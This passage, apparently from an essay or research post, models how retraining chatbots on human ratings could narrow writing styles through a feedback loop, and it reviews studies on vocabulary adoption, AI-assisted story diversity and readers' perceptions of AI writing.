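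In each round, the developer collects new ratings and retrains from a starting model that gives both kinds of answer equally often. The formula for the ideal tuned model then gives the new odds of a conventional answer:

new x / (1 − new x) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The table starts with a slight excess of conventional answers and sets β at 0.1.

| Share of conventional answers | k = 0.2 | k = 0.05 | k = −0.2 |
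|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| After one round | 60% | 52% | 40% |
| After two rounds | 69% | 51% | 69% |
| After three rounds | 82% | 51% | 18% |

The excess grows until about 98% of answers are conventional when k is 0.2, but shrinks toward zero when k is 0.05. When the share of conventional answers is near 50%, each round multiplies its distance from 50% by k/β, so that distance grows if k is greater than β. This resembles Qiu and colleagues' threshold, because the result depends on both the model's effect on people and their effect on the model.

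A negative k represents people getting bored with familiar answers. If k is only slightly negative, the model returns to an even mix of conventional and unusual answers. At −0.2, each round overcorrects, and the model swings between the two.

The threshold depends on which model retraining starts from. If the developer instead starts from the previous round's model and penalises movement away from it, the new preference adds to the old one, so the excess grows for any positive k. At k = 0.05, the share would rise from 55% to 57% and then 61%.

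Narrow answers don't prove that a loop exists. If 52% of raters had always preferred conventional answers, whatever they had been reading, a single round at β = 0.1 would make 69% of answers conventional, and further rounds would change nothing. If their reading also influenced their preferences, with k = 0.05, the share would rise to about 80% over several rounds. A weak loop could therefore add to the effect of an existing preference without making nearly all answers conventional. To detect such a loop, researchers would have to show that raters' choices had changed because of what they had read.

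### Borrowed words

No one seems to have measured k directly for ratings of chatbots' answers. The closest evidence is an experiment by Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup", and the researchers chose the word at random for each person. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. When they had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time.

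Switching from a chatbot that always said "cup" to one that always said "mug" would raise the share of people choosing "mug" from 37% to 63%. If these choices were ratings, k would be about 0.26, well above a β of 0.1. But participants were naming objects, not judging answers, and they made their choices within minutes of the game. In ordinary life they would also hear other people say "cup". The result makes a positive k plausible but doesn't show how large it would be for users rating essays or advice.

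The weeks-long experiment proposed earlier could measure k for one round of training. To test the whole loop, researchers would also have to retrain the models on the new ratings and repeat the process. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) also argue in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that feedback between people and machines may need to be studied over several rounds or longer periods.

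Yakura and colleagues also searched 737,083 hours of podcasts for words that chatbots favour. The podcasts were unscripted, so speakers couldn't paste in text that a model wrote. The study compared each word's frequency with a forecast based on words that ChatGPT doesn't particularly favour but that had followed a similar trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, speakers used "delve" 44% more than forecast between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, although the rise was clear for only 13.

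Use of "delve" then fell. In recent months, it has been 15% below the forecast in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample covering all subjects. Other words, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed above their forecasts.

The same reversal appears in academic writing, where it has two competing explanations. According to *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in research abstracts after March and April 2024, around the time researchers publicly identified them as signs of AI use. This suggests that writers started to avoid them. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, instead attributes the decline to newer models using the words less often. It argues that writers hiding their use of AI would have dropped all the well-known words, but only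 some declined.

That argument isn't decisive, because writers may have heard only about the most notorious words. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) lists both explanations as possible, along with a shift to other models. The podcasts suggest that avoidance played some part, because if people had merely stopped picking up "delve" from models, its use should have returned to the forecast level rather than fallen below it.

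A model's habit may therefore spread while people don't notice it and become unpopular once they can name it. Only 15 of the 496 participants in the picture game noticed the chatbot's choice of words. The conference papers kept a wider vocabulary and denser wording after the notorious words became less common. In the small model, k may be positive for unnoticed habits and negative for recognised ones.

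Public mockery could help cause that change. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, trace norms to widely shared patterns of approval and disapproval. Other people can see a joke about "delve" and learn to avoid the word. A thumbs up goes only to the company, so it can train a model without showing other users what anyone considers acceptable.

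### Stories written with AI

People also take ideas from models. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and others could ask for up to five.

Access to one idea raised a story's similarity to the others in its group by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, and access to five raised it by 0.72 points. The unaided stories' scores had a range of 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Later papers sometimes report these percentages as the rise in similarity itself, which makes the effect look much larger.

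Another 600 people each read six stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. They rated stories by writers offered one AI idea 5.4% more novel than stories by unaided writers, and stories by writers offered five ideas 8.1% more novel. Someone who reads only six stories can't tell that hundreds of others resemble them, so training on such ratings could reward the ideas that make stories more alike, even if readers value novelty.

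Readers also said that stories from the five-idea group had done more to change what they expected of future stories. Studies rarely ask about expectations this directly, but the answers don't show what readers had come to expect or whether the change lasted.

Other experiments have also found that people's work is more alike when they use AI. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes a study in which ideas that people developed with ChatGPT were more alike than those developed without it. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six experiments with 1,017 participants and found that work done with AI was less varied by 0.86 standard deviations (95% interval 0.40 to 1.33). Without one outlying study, the difference was 0.66. Results vary widely between studies, but the pooled result still shows a reduction whichever study is left out.

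The reduction may depend on giving everyone similar ideas. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated much of Doshi and Hauser's experiment with story ideas that GPT-4o wrote in the voices of ten invented characters, such as a technology enthusiast from the Caribbean who loves comedy. Ideas from different characters had an average similarity of 82.9 out of 100, compared with 91.0 for ideas from the original prompt.

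People who used these ideas wrote stories at least as varied as those of people working alone. Wan and Kalman deliberately changed the ideas, so their study isn't a failed replication. It shows that people can work with AI without their stories becoming more alike, but someone has to supply the variety, and most people won't invent ten characters before asking for a story idea.

Convergence in these experiments also doesn't measure k. Writers may use an idea because it is in front of them and still prefer something different the next day. To test for the loop, researchers would need to know whether the experiment changed which stories people liked. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which people's output stayed more alike after they stopped using AI. That would fit a lasting change in taste,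 but people can keep writing in a certain way without preferring to read it.

### Distaste that depends on recognition

If people recognised a chatbot's style and disliked it, training the next model on their ratings would make it use that style less. The trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study reacted this way, but the general readers didn't.

People can also like AI writing without recognising it. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared AI and human texts. They found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, yet tended to assume the more readable text was human. Someone with this belief could dislike AI writing in principle while repeatedly choosing it in blind comparisons.

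Familiarity with AI may not turn people against AI writing. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI generally reacted more favourably when they learned that AI had helped to write a text. The study didn't assign people different amounts of experience with AI, so people who already liked AI may have learned more about it.

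### Rival models and separate tastes

A person who uses several chatbots, or still reads mostly human writing, sees more than one model's style. In the small model, if a chatbot supplies only 40% of what its raters read and the rest is an even mix of conventional and unusual text, a k of 0.2 has the effect of a k of 0.08. That is below the threshold at β = 0.1, so the loop dies away. But if rival companies train their models towards the same style, people who switch between them will still see mostly that style.

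Nguyen and colleagues' work shows how much depends on the number of people who use the same model. They collected stories and scientific hypotheses from people working with and without a Qwen model, then calculated how varied the results would be if different shares of a population used it. If a is the share who do, the average difference between two people's work is

(1 − a)² · D_people + a² · D_AI + 2a(1 − a) · D_mixed

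D_people is the average difference between two people working alone, D_AI is the average difference between two people using the AI, and D_mixed is the average difference between one of each. Suppose D_people and D_mixed are both 0.6 and D_AI is 0.3. The average difference across the population falls from 0.6 to 0.525 when half the population uses the AI, and to 0.3 when everyone does. Most of the fall happens after half the population has adopted the AI, as people working alone become scarce.

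In the experiments, variety fell most when people copied the AI's answer and less when they wrote the draft or finished it themselves. Closer interaction and using a mix of models or characters also reduced the loss of variety. But using AI improved the rated quality of the work and often saved time, so each person had a reason to use it even if the group's work became less varied.

Competition between current models may restore only some of the variety, since Davey and colleagues found that answers from different models were still more alike than answers from different people.

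Style settings could preserve differences in users' tastes if the developer trained each setting only on ratings from people who chose it. If all ratings were pooled, a majority's taste for a warm tone could crowd out a minority's taste for a blunt one. Qiu and colleagues warn that personalising models to each user would merely replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Different users would then get different answers, but the answers each user gets might still become more repetitive.
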